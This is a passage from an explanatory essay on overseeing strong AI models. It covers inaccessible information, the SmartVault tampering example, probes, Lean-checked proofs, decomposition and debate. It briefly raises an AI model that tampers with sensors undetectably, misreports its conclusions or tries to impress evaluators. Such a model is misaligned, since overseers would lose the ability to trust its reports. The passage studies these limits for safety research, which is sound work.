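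In all of these experiments, weak supervision worked when the student could already reason but did not do so reliably. That is encouraging for training a model to analyse programs carefully. But the researchers measured success on questions with known answers, and did not test whether a student would honestly report a conclusion when its supervisor could not tell whether it was true.

### Intuitions without arguments

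One advantage of computed answers over stored ones is that the steps leading to them may be open to inspection. A stored judgment may have no argument behind it. An experienced programmer may feel sure that some code will be hard to maintain, and most people can tell which of two towers of cards is more likely to fall. Asked why, they may be able to say little except that such feelings have usually been right before. A network trained on millions of examples could have many such intuitions, and the Leela network's recognition of chess fortresses may be one.

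Alignment researchers call information *inaccessible* if people can neither check it directly nor expect to get it as a by-product of training a model on things they can check. For example, what appears on a computer's screen is accessible, but whether an attacker controls the computer may not be. The tampering in the SmartVault example is also inaccessible. Similarly, people can test on themselves whether an argument is convincing, but whether it is correct may be inaccessible.

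A stored answer is easier to read out of a model than a computed one, but harder to justify. If a probe's output surprises its users, they can judge it only by the probe's record on other questions. When a model computes an answer and writes out the derivation, people can examine the derivation without having to trust the model.

The advantage is partial, because long derivations usually contain intuitions. An analysis of a program may include the sentence "This module is unlikely to receive malformed data", and the only support for it may be the model's experience of similar code. People can follow every inference around that sentence and still be unable to assess it. Relying only on claims they can check would also have a drawback, just as a company run entirely on easily measured results would neglect what it could not measure, such as the quality of its code and the goodwill of its customers.

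### Checking instead of eliciting

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

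Elicitation is unnecessary for a result with a complete Lean proof, because a small program independent of the model confirms that the conclusion follows. It does not matter whether the model believes the theorem, found the proof by intuition or by long search, or was trying to impress its evaluators. People only have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, which is a much smaller task but not a trivial one. For example, if a slip in the definition of a property means that no number has it, a theorem about every number with that property is automatically true.

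The other manuscripts raise the same problem as the 100,000-line program. If we ask the model whether a proof is correct, or probe its activations as it rereads the proof, the resulting judgment may repeat the mistakes of the original reasoning. The reliable alternative is for mathematicians to read the proofs. If a specialist needed a week for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 14 years of work.

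Formal checking also works for some questions about programs. Software can verify a proof of an exactly defined property, such as that a program never reads beyond the end of a list or that two people cannot withdraw the same money. But "safe to run" has no exact definition, because it depends on what the users want and what attackers might try. A formal proof can establish that the program meets its specification, but people still have to judge whether the specification covers everything they care about.

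*Decomposition* can help when no formal proof is available. It divides a large question into parts small enough for a person, or a trusted weaker model, to answer. It suits a safety review in which each function has a stated purpose and a narrow connection to the rest. It works badly when the flaw comes from many parts acting together, because each reviewer may correctly report that nothing is wrong with the part they saw. It also cannot recover an intuition that a strong model formed from millions of examples if none of the small questions elicits it.

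In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. The judge does not have to follow the whole argument, because each side has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Suppose the sides disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. They compare their results at the halfway point. If these differ, the first mistake is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. After ten comparisons, a single step remains, and the judge can check it by hand.

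This works because every step of the calculation has a definite result that both debaters can work out. But many arguments about complex programs depend on estimates, or on claims that neither side can test. If one debater asserts that the smaller prime factor of a 300-digit number ends in 7, even an honest and capable opponent cannot refute it, and the judge has no step to check.
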